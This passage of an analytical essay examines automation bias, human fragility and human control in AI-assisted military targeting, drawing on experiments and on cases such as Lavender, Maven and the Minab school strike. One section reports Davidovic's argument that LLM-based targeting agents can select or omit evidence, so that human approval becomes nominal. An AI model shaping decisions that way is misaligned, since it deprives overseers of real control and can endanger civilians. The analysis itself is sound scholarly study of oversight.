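Numbness might make conduct better or worse. A soldier who feels little may be less likely to lash out in a rage, but also less likely to be stopped by pity. Researchers would have to measure numbness separately to find out, and Warner and colleagues did not. They used the same kind of questionnaire as the Air Force's drone surveys and applied a cut-off of 50 to the total score.

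Such a total measures numbness poorly. A soldier who gives the maximum score of 5 to feeling emotionally numb, feeling cut off from other people and having lost interest in things, and the minimum of 1 to the other 14 items, would total 29. That is far below the cut-off, so the survey would put him in the healthy group. Another soldier could reach 50, and be put in the PTSD group, by having moderate trouble with nearly everything else, including nightmares and angry outbursts, while reporting no numbness.

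In the drone surveys, too, most crew members who said they felt numb did not have the full pattern of PTSD symptoms, so neither the 4.22 before adjustment nor the 1.00 after it is a result about numb operators.

Some people may avoid PTSD by becoming more comfortable with violence. *Enjoying the violence of war* (2023) cites evidence that a substantial number of combatants can come to enjoy killing and injuring, and that this can make their PTSD less severe. A squadron commander who looked only at PTSD scores might consider such a person the healthiest member of the crew.

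Exhaustion might produce something like numbness without any trauma. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* cites an experiment in which two nights without sleep lowered people's scores for empathy, self-control and positive thinking. The participants rated themselves, and feeling less empathy does not prove that they would notice fewer people in danger. Still, the result suggests that a crew member who feels nothing after a run of night shifts may need sleep more than therapy.

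The experiments on moral dilemmas are better evidence than the battlefield surveys on whether numbness leads to worse decisions. In those experiments, people with impaired emotion were more willing to accept direct harm to save a larger number of people, but none of them had become numb from watching strikes. Numbness plausibly worsens some decisions about force, but the evidence is indirect and does not show how often or by how much.

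### Why strike records would struggle to settle it

It would be difficult to use real strikes to compare the decisions of tired, distressed or numb crews with those of other crews, because researchers would need many decisions and would have to know which ones were wrong. Suppose rested crews wrongly approve 2% of strikes and exhausted crews wrongly approve 4%. Researchers would need about 1,140 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With only 200 decisions from each group, they would probably find no clear difference, and a commander could take this as proof that exhaustion does no harm.

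Simulated strikes would produce more mistakes to study, since researchers can choose hard cases and already know who was in the building. They could show crews the same kind of footage at the start and end of a run of night shifts, and record each time how many children the crews overlooked and how many real threats they let go. Olsen's cadets have already done something similar on paper. The strain of a real strike would be hard to reproduce, because an operator who knows that nobody will die may concentrate less or decide more calmly. Sleep loss is easier to reproduce than guilt or fear, which is one reason researchers know more about exhaustion than about numbness.

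## What happens to attention and responsibility when AI proposes the targets?

A rested, calm and well-trained operator can still exercise little judgement when a machine has taken over most of the work that required it. The main American example of AI decision support is the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to find possible targets in drone video and other intelligence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that about 20 people using Maven in the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and helped to produce and rank targets, according to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026).

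Twenty people have far less time to examine each target than 2,000 had, unless they leave most of the examining to the software. Critics fear that people who rely on the software this way will stop paying attention, defer to its proposals, and feel less responsible for the result. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

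### Waiting for something to go wrong

Ingvild Bode, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, writes that the problem of operators' attention is much older than Maven. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025), she explains that engineers began automating air defences in the 1960s because low-flying anti-ship missiles arrived too fast for existing systems. The French Crotale, for example, finds and tracks targets by itself, and its operator has a short time to override it. As machines took over more of the work, operators went from actively controlling weapons to passively supervising them. They may have nothing useful to do until an alarm sounds, and then have only a couple of seconds to decide.

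An operator who has tracked an aircraft by hand for ten minutes knows that it has kept to an airliner's route, while one who looks up when the alarm sounds still has to work this out. The period an operator has missed can be much longer with loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until they find something to attack. The models Bode examined can stay up for between 15 minutes and six hours. An operator could launch one over an empty street at noon and have to approve a target there at five, when people have come home.

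Elke Schwarz, the political theorist who co-wrote *Crimes of Dispassion*, calls the shortage of time a temporal limit on human control. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, she also describes a cognitive limit, which concerns how people think when they use computers, and an epistemic limit, which concerns what they can know about how a computer reaches its results. She argues that armies have little incentive to slow autonomous weapons down because speed is their main attraction. In her view, predictive software also creates urgency by presenting each prediction as something to act on.

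Schwarz gives a civilian example of lost attention in a later article, *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. In 2016 a Tesla driving itself failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the bright sky behind it. The driver had come to rely on the car and was distracted, so he did not brake, and the crash killed him.

An officer reviewing a long list of targets is never idle, but she has too little attention for each one. Bode mentions both this overload and the underload of operators who have too little to do. Her evidence comes from the design of these weapons and from disasters, including the destruction of three airliners. It makes lost attention a plausible cause of such disasters, but does not show how quickly an operator's attention fades.

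### Sharkey's five levels of control

Even someone who is paying attention may accept a bad proposal. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, writes that people using fast, System 1 thinking suppress doubt, invent intentions and fail to consider what evidence is missing. They may see farmers loading rakes onto a truck and think the rakes are rifles, or see a man shooting at a wolf to protect his goats and think he is a fighter. They also tend to believe suggestions, so they are inclined from the start to accept a target that a computer has picked.

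Schwarz bases the cognitive limit she describes on Sharkey's argument. She accepts that training and experience might overcome this limit, but doubts that operators can learn how an AI system goes wrong well enough to know when to distrust it.

Sharkey sorts weapons into five levels of human control:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person who knows the target area deliberates, starts the attack and can stop it | Ideal |
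| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | Software picks a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable, because of automation bias |
| 4 | Software picks a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it within a short time | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software picks a target and attacks without anyone's involvement | Unacceptable |

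He rejects level 3 because of an experiment by Mary Cummings, the engineer who described the "moral buffer". Her participants supervised simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight, and those working at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong.

The line between levels 2 and 3 is less clear than it appears in the table. Sharkey himself warns that people given a ranked list may simply accept the top entry, in which case they are approving a target rather than choosing one. Level 3 also covers very different situations. An officer with ten minutes, a live video feed and an analyst to question is at the same level as one with 20 seconds and a name, but only the first has much chance of finding a mistake.

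Sharkey's example of level 4 comes from the invasion of Iraq in 2003 (he gives the year as 2004), when American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. He attributes the errors to the crews having to decide quickly whether to veto an attack. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a broader failure in which the Patriot's automatic tracking and its system for telling friend from foe both went wrong, and the army's established practice was to default to the automated settings. The crews therefore deferred to the system partly because of army policy. Whoever set that policy had more time to think than the crews did, and shares responsibility for the deaths.

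### How often do people follow bad advice?

Most experiments on automation bias have been fairly small, and few have involved military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was their own side's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

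Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Those with the least background in AI did so after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, those with a moderate background after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. People who had done well during practice were also less likely to change their answers.

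These figures are a poor measure of automation bias, because people who change their answers may be correcting a mistake. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. They counted wrong advice separately and used only the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516), and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592).

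Those percentages understate the risk because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following its advice and civilians had an 18.2% chance, after adjustment for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. The cadets' lower rate is more impressive because they had got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, so they had more correct answers that they could have abandoned.

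Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. This number is hard to trust because they counted cadets as rejecting correct advice if they didn't change their answer. Their 516 rounds also nearly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed with her.

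People can reject correct information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, writing that its combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner. The navy's investigation supports only the narrower claim that the system correctly recorded the aircraft's climb.

The cadets' results suggest that military training helps, but the difference could also come from how the academy selects its cadets or from the three years between the two surveys, when many people first used AI chatbots. Even the civilians rejected wrong advice most of the time, which counts against Schwarz's claim that outcomes are "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions".

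Deference may be more common in a real operations room than in these experiments. Participants in both experiments had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a proposed target usually has no earlier answer of her own to defend. The experimental AI was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently very accurate, presumably because they stop checking. However, Horowitz and Kahn mention research showing that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, such as overlooking a child the software has not flagged.

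### One permitted action

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how software that narrows people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight, an alarm announced a problem such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one, always keeping the best action. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

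Only the group with one permitted action felt significantly less responsible. Those people also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. People who could choose between two actions felt about as responsible as those who could choose among six. But the restrictions significantly improved decisions only when they left a single action, so the group that performed best also felt least responsible.

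The paper is inconsistent about whether people shifted responsibility onto the AI. Its summary states that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but its results report a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Ratings of the AI's developer did not change.

If an officer who can only approve or reject a strike does nothing, the people in the house live. She therefore has a real alternative, provided that her commander lets her use it and does not treat each refusal as a delay. Her position otherwise seems similar to that of the one-action group, whose participants could also refuse but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues call that group's option to refuse a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing could not save the drone.

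The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. The people with six options felt responsible for the last crash although no action could have prevented it, and those with one option were right to feel less responsible. An army could exploit this error by offering its officers extra options that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn designers against doing so.

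People may feel even less responsible at Sharkey's level 4, where the attack goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. An officer who doesn't veto an attack may therefore feel less guilty than one who approves it.

Besides how someone feels, responsibility depends on whether the decision is their own, a condition that Schwarz, like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, takes from Fischer and Ravizza. An officer who can explain why a man is on the list only by saying that the software put him there does not meet this condition. A crowded chain of command makes this worse, because the analyst can point to the officer's approval and the officer to the analyst's check.

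### What the data leaves out

In Schwarz's account, the epistemic limit is that an operator often cannot find out what a recommendation is based on. In 2010, trading algorithms drove the Dow Jones share index down about 600 points within minutes, and investigators needed years to work out why. An officer has to judge target recommendations from software that may be just as hard to understand.

AI systems can use only information that someone has recorded in a form they can process. A database may record that a man made calls to a fighter, but not that the fighter is his brother-in-law and they were arranging a wedding. Schwarz notes that AI reliably sorts things into fixed categories, such as chairs and cats, but has more trouble with relationships, such as friendship and enmity.

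Summers makes a similar point about policy. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser on whether they should. A lawful strike might still lose the army the help of local people it relies on for information. No fixed rule settles whether forces should strike, so an officer who checks only whether a target meets the software's criteria may never consider that question.

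### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published the best-known allegations about AI and rubber-stamping. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported that a system had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. According to Common Dreams, the report relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find targets.

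The most quoted detail comes from one of these officers, who said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man (Longreads' *Lavender*, 2024). The army allegedly allowed this even though it knew that the system made what it regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, some of them involving people with only a loose connection to an armed group.

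The Israeli military disputes this picture. In a reply quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. Neither this rule nor one officer's account of 20-second checks shows how analysts generally worked. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two sides' accounts partly compatible and argues that the central question is whether people analysed and vetted the names before passing them on for attack.

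In a footnote citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected how confident commanders had decided they needed to be in a target. If that is right, automation bias is the wrong explanation. A commander who knowingly accepts a 10% error rate is choosing how many mistaken targets to tolerate, not deferring to a machine, and he is responsible for those mistakes even if every analyst follows the procedure perfectly.

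Israel's use of the system is well established, but the time spent on each target and the 10% error rate remain allegations by unnamed sources. Without records of individual reviews, outsiders cannot tell how often analysts rejected a name.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children. Donald Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility by September.

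The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. Their accounts point to at least three different failures.

One was outdated data. American intelligence had listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it was a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the correction never reached the commanders. This detail comes from Bloomberg, as summarised by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and reposted by E. Pluribus Unum (2026) as *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*. The sourcing is weak, but other reports also cite outdated information as a cause.

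Another was human error. Sgourdou (2026), in HuffPost Greece, relays a CNN report that military personnel ignored warnings about old entries in the database. If the report is true, they went ahead despite having reason to doubt the data.

The third was reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site and that investigators listed overreliance on AI as a cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which overstates the finding because AI was only one of several causes.

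The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision in the Minab strike. He may well be right, but that would not show whether automation bias was to blame. An officer could have read the file carefully, found a naval facility in it and approved the strike in good conscience. Automation bias would be to blame only if she had enough information or time that she should have doubted the recommendation. According to *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026), the strike was one of about 1,000 on the first day of the war. If a single team had reviewed them all that day, it would have had about 86 seconds for each, but planners may have examined many of them weeks earlier.

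In 2019 the analyst looked at the site and saw a school, which is the best evidence that careful human attention could have prevented the deaths. The organisation then failed to pass on what the analyst had seen.

Since the strike, US Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, while Palantir has changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. These changes address stale data, but they could also worsen automation bias, because an officer may be even less inclined to question a target that the software has marked as checked.

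### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported a case in which AI was used well before anyone proposed an attack. According to Keating, American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from an "entirely false" report by an intelligence analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the mistake. One source told CNN the incident "almost started a war".

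Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but CNN's report does not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. The analyst might have accepted an invented answer without checking it, asked a bad question, or misread a correct answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that long before AI, bad officers failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

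The officers who ordered the boarding probably read a report with a human analyst's name on it. Even if they were wary of AI, they could have trusted it without knowing. A rule that a person must approve every use of force would not have helped, because people approved each step. Someone's check caught the error in time, but nobody outside the military knows whether that was because of the procedure or luck.

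### A thousand targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. One team of reviewers spends 20 seconds on each target and catches 20% of the mistakes. Another team spends ten minutes on each and catches 80%. These figures are invented, and the example assumes for simplicity that neither team rejects a correct target.

| Time per target | Total review time | Mistakes caught | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approved targets |
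|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Ten minutes | 167 hours | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |

Both teams have a human in the loop for every strike, but the hurried team approves four times as many wrong targets as the careful one. The careful review takes 161 more hours and catches 60 more mistakes, or one for every 2.7 extra hours. About 21 people could finish the careful review in an eight-hour shift. An army that can buy a thousand missiles can staff that review, although it might not want to wait while the reviewers find the hard cases and brief each other on them.

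Larger lists are harder to review. At ten minutes each, 37,000 names would take about 6,170 hours, or nearly 39 days for 20 people working eight hours a day. At 20 seconds each, they could finish in less than two days.

Better software would make fewer mistakes but could make each one harder to catch. If only ten of the 1,000 targets were wrong, a careful reviewer would see one about every 17 hours, or roughly every two shifts, and might well stop expecting to find any. If that lowered her catch rate from 80% to 20%, she would approve eight wrong targets. That is still fewer than the 20 the careful team approves with the worse software, but she would contribute very little, catching only two mistakes.

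Reviewers also cannot catch mistakes that do not show in the file. Suppose that 40 of the original 100 wrong targets come from old database entries, like the one for the school in Minab, and look sound on the screen. If the careful team catches 80% of the other 60, it still approves 52 wrong targets. A second team using the same database would miss the same 40. Somebody would have to check each site against newer information to find them.

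## Is human fragility a reason to let machines decide?

An army whose operators are tired, frightened or rushed could give them more rest and more time, or it could let machines decide instead. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In his view, a machine that still made some unlawful attacks would save civilian lives if it made fewer than a soldier in the same situation.

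Arkin gave six reasons to expect this:

- A machine does not need to protect itself, so if it cannot tell whether a man is armed, it can wait and risk being hit.
- Engineers can give it better senses than a person has, such as radar that sees through walls.
- It feels no fear, anger or frustration.
- It need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, which may have led the crew of the *Vincennes* to misread an airliner.
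- It can combine information from many sources much faster than a person can.
- Alongside soldiers, it could record and report violations by anyone, which might make the soldiers behave better.

In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin wrote that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He thought that if machines proved better, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

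Several of these advantages do not require a machine to make the decision. A drone crew in Nevada, like a machine, has no need to protect itself. Better sensors, faster analysis and automatic reporting of violations could support a human operator, although waiting for her to decide would use up some of the time saved. The case for replacing a remote operator therefore rests mainly on her emotions and her tendency to distort evidence.

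The ship's own system did not mistake the airliner's climb for a dive, and a machine deciding whether to fire probably wouldn't have either. But a machine programmed to fire on any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 nautical miles would have shot the airliner down sooner than Captain Rogers did, because he held fire at that distance.

### What Arkin's surveys can support

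Arkin relied heavily on the US Army's 2006 survey in Iraq for evidence of human failings. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines surveyed admitted to mistreating civilians or their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% agreed with treating all of them as insurgents. Arkin concluded that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training.

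The survey supports his claim that there is room for improvement. It also linked mistreatment to anger, which a machine would not feel. But no machine took part, so the survey cannot show that one would do better. The 10% is a share of people, not of decisions, and it does not count wrongful shots.

Arkin also lists results that suggest two problems an army could address without building robots. Over a quarter of soldiers and a third of marines did not agree that their leaders had made it clear that they must not mistreat civilians. Despite their ethics training, about three in ten had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do.

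Arkin's practical proposals were more cautious than his slogan. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he listed "daunting problems", including how to tell fighters from civilians and make responsibility clear. He wanted armies to use such weapons only in narrow situations, to support soldiers, and he backed a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, has since made a broader version of the argument in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He says critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, is immune to anger and fear, and reliably does what he intends. In a reply to his own critics, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller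 (2025) argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers. He expects some weapons to meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but thinks none may ever meet it in close fighting in crowded cities.

### Deciding before launch

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can control an unsupervised weapon through limits they set before launching it. The paper first appeared online in November 2025.

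Some limits come from the equipment. A short-range weapon cannot reach a distant city, and one armed with only a grenade cannot destroy a tall building. Other limits restrict when and where the weapon can operate, such as a timer that switches it off after an hour. Commanders can also restrict its targets by requiring matching readings from several sensors before it fires, or by loading a list of markings that identify what it must never attack.

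Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and ground-vibration sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still out. If it hit a bulldozer anyway, Wood would say the commander had still controlled the weapon, just as a soldier controls a grenade that he throws into a building without knowing exactly who is inside. On this view, people need to control the "policy loop", in which they set the rules, but can be absent from the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them.

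He therefore rejects Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement that a weapon track moral reasons. A thermostat can't detect that a cold room will make a visiting colleague ill, but its owner still controls it. If the colleague falls ill, the owner has used that control badly.

This approach could reduce the problem of fragile operators, because it moves the main decision from an officer with 20 seconds on a night shift to a planner who has time to reconsider and ask a colleague to check. Wood thinks AI decision support can threaten human control more than an autonomous weapon does. He calls autonomous weapons "will-extending" because the person who launches one has to think through the attack beforehand, and decision support "will-offloading" because someone who approves a computer's suggestions may stop exercising judgement. But this contrast depends on how people use the systems, since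 a hurried planner could accept an autonomous weapon's default settings as thoughtlessly as an officer accepts a proposed target.

The Israeli Harpy, which dives onto enemy radars, shows that limits set in advance can miss later changes. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his 2023 evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark notes that the Harpy attacks only equipment, within fixed limits on time and place. But people may walk up to the radar after launch, and the Harpy is apparently not designed to call off its attack if they do.

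Some loitering munitions can circle for hours, whereas an artillery shell lands soon after it is fired. This difference weakens a reply Wood could make, that nobody controls every outcome of a shell either. The duty to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is wrong has little effect if nobody is watching. Limits set in advance therefore work best on short missions and in places where little can change, such as the open sea.

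Wood says that precautions must grow as the weapon operates further away and for longer. He also assumes that the people who launch it are competent and acting in good faith, and that the weapon does not learn in the field. His argument that such weapons can be under control does not amount to recommending them.

### What a human in the loop may fail to add

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, questions whether keeping a person in the loop achieves what people want from it. Some weapons, such as a ship's defences against fast missiles, work worse with a person in the loop. If people want a human in the loop for safety, it is hard to justify keeping one who makes the weapon less safe.

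In other cases, the person's control may be an illusion. Davidovic describes a hypothetical targeting system whose testers keep rejecting correct identifications when something that looks like a school bus is nearby. The developers remove that detail from the screen, and the testers then agree with the software more often. The results improve, but the developers have designed the screen to get people to accept the software's answers, and an officer using the system might not see a real school bus.

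Davidovic also doubts that choosing one target is morally different from drawing a box on a map and describing what may be attacked inside it. Suppose an operator attacks a man because he wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. She could instead give a machine the same description and let it attack anyone who fits. If the information is equally good, Davidovic sees no moral difference except in which method works better. But the information may not stay equally good, because an operator who has chosen one man can check him again before firing. A mistake in the description would also affect everyone who fits it.

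Her later work is more pessimistic about one kind of AI. Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) examines agents built on large language models, which can plan their own steps, choose which sensors to consult, and use what they remember from earlier tasks. An agent that assembles the picture of the battlefield also determines which evidence counts and when to ask a person for help. In a summary of the paper, Davidovic compares it to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi, so that the officer largely determines the outcome even though the prosecutor brings the charge.

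She thinks judgement before launch does not solve this problem, because neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain why the agent led to one target rather than another. She concludes that armies cannot now justify using these agents to combine intelligence or manage battles where lives are at stake. Her conclusion is compatible with Wood's argument, which excludes weapons that learn in the field. She still holds her earlier doubts, since she wants governments to stop treating a nominal human presence as a safeguard.

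### Better than which humans?

Enemark objects to using "the record of human frailty rather than the potential for human improvement" as the standard for machines. He points out that if soldiers began to behave worse, the same reasoning would allow machines to behave worse too.

Enemark's objection shows that Heller's test is incomplete, because "human soldiers" could mean exhausted or rested ones. Suppose exhausted crews wrongly approve 4% of strikes, rested crews 2%, and a machine 3%. The machine is better than the crews the army has, but worse than the crews it could have if it changed the rota. A civilian in danger may not care why the machine is safer, but an army that exhausts its operators should not be able to use their exhaustion to justify replacing them.

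The comparison should also include people who use AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) gives an example from August 2009, when he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility.

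Ramos thinks that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting a machine decide in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling the difference requires human judgement of context and intention. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean.

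His own mistake supports his case for AI that looks for contradictions, but not his claim that people are better at making the final decision. He had been fighting for most of a day, all his sources agreed, and his judgement failed. His claim is partly about what AI can do, and researchers could test it by showing people and machines the same scenes. His acceptance of responsibility is a separate point, which would still matter if a machine were more accurate.

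### The people behind the machine

Even without an operator, people still design, brief and deploy the weapon, and they can be biased or tired too. Marta Bo, a legal scholar whom Heller quotes, notes that people label the data a machine learns from, choose which features it uses, and evaluate the results. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, another reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic (2025) warn of systems trained on limited, artificial or unsuitable data.

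Heller answers that soldiers bring their own biases into battle, and that no army can train them for everything they will face. A machine can be trained on far more situations because it does not need to eat or sleep. Its training also doesn't have to include the fear of death, which no exercise can safely recreate for a soldier.

He is right that the workshop has advantages. A designer can work rested, and colleagues can check her work. But her errors can spread further. If a tired labeller marks farmers carrying rakes as men with rifles, every weapon trained on those images may repeat the mistake, whereas a tired soldier makes it only on his own patrol. More practice helps only if it resembles the war that follows. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy report, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can make errors with high confidence in another, and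 that neither operators nor current systems reliably detect these errors in real time.

The commander who deploys the weapon may also be exhausted. If he sets the target area over the wrong valley, the machine's lack of fear will not protect the people who live there.

### Three different comparisons

People want a human involved for different reasons. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that policies need to distinguish the ways people can exert control. According to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works, she wants policies to state why people should be involved, how, and in what. The debate about fragility often combines three questions that can have different answers, namely whether people or machines make fewer mistakes on average, which could cause the worst disaster, and which can answer for the harm.

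Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) explains that a machine may do better than people under normal conditions but fail badly outside them. If other weapons of the same type share the fault, many could fail at once. Scharre defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do after it fails and before a person can correct it.

Suppose an army makes 100 decisions to attack each day for 100 days. Human crews get 3% wrong, with each mistake independent of the others. Machines get 1% wrong on 99 of the days, but on the other day a faulty update or an enemy trick affects all of them, and 80% of their attacks are wrong. The numbers are invented:

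| | Human crews | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks on an ordinary day | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong attacks on the worst day | About 8 | 80 |
| Wrong attacks over 100 days | 300 | 179 |
| Average error rate | 3% | 1.8% |

The machines make fewer wrong attacks than people on average, but far more on their worst day. If each wrong attack does the same harm, the army should still prefer the machines. But 80 wrong attacks in a day could do more harm than the same number spread over months, for instance by destroying a squadron of friendly aircraft or drawing another country into the war.

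The average depends on how often bad days occur. If they occurred more than about once in 40 days, the machines would do worse on both measures. Testing could easily miss them. If each day had a 1% chance of being bad, a 50-day trial would have about a 60% chance of including no bad days, and the machines would then appear to have an error rate of only 1%.

Human mistakes are not independent either. Every planner using a database that lists a school as a naval base may repeat the error, so eight is probably too low a figure for the crews' worst day. But a machine may repeat a mistake faster than anyone can notice it.

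A supervisor could therefore be valuable even if she judged individual targets poorly. If she stopped the machines after 25 attacks on the bad day, about 20 attacks would have been wrong instead of 80. The crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could at least reach the equipment and disable it (Defense One, 2015). A weapon out of reach could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and a software "kill switch" would work only while the communications link was up and the weapon still responded to commands.

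Having a human approve each attack does not always leave someone better able to answer for the harm. Ramos could answer for his decision because he had made it himself and knew why. An officer who approved a target in 20 seconds may know almost nothing about it, and Enemark warns against blaming a "predesignated scapegoat" who could neither understand the machine nor intervene. The commander who chose the place, time and targets for Wood's anti-tank weapon could answer better than that officer. But with Davidovic's agents, it might be impossible to find anyone whose decision explains the attack.

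### What evidence could settle

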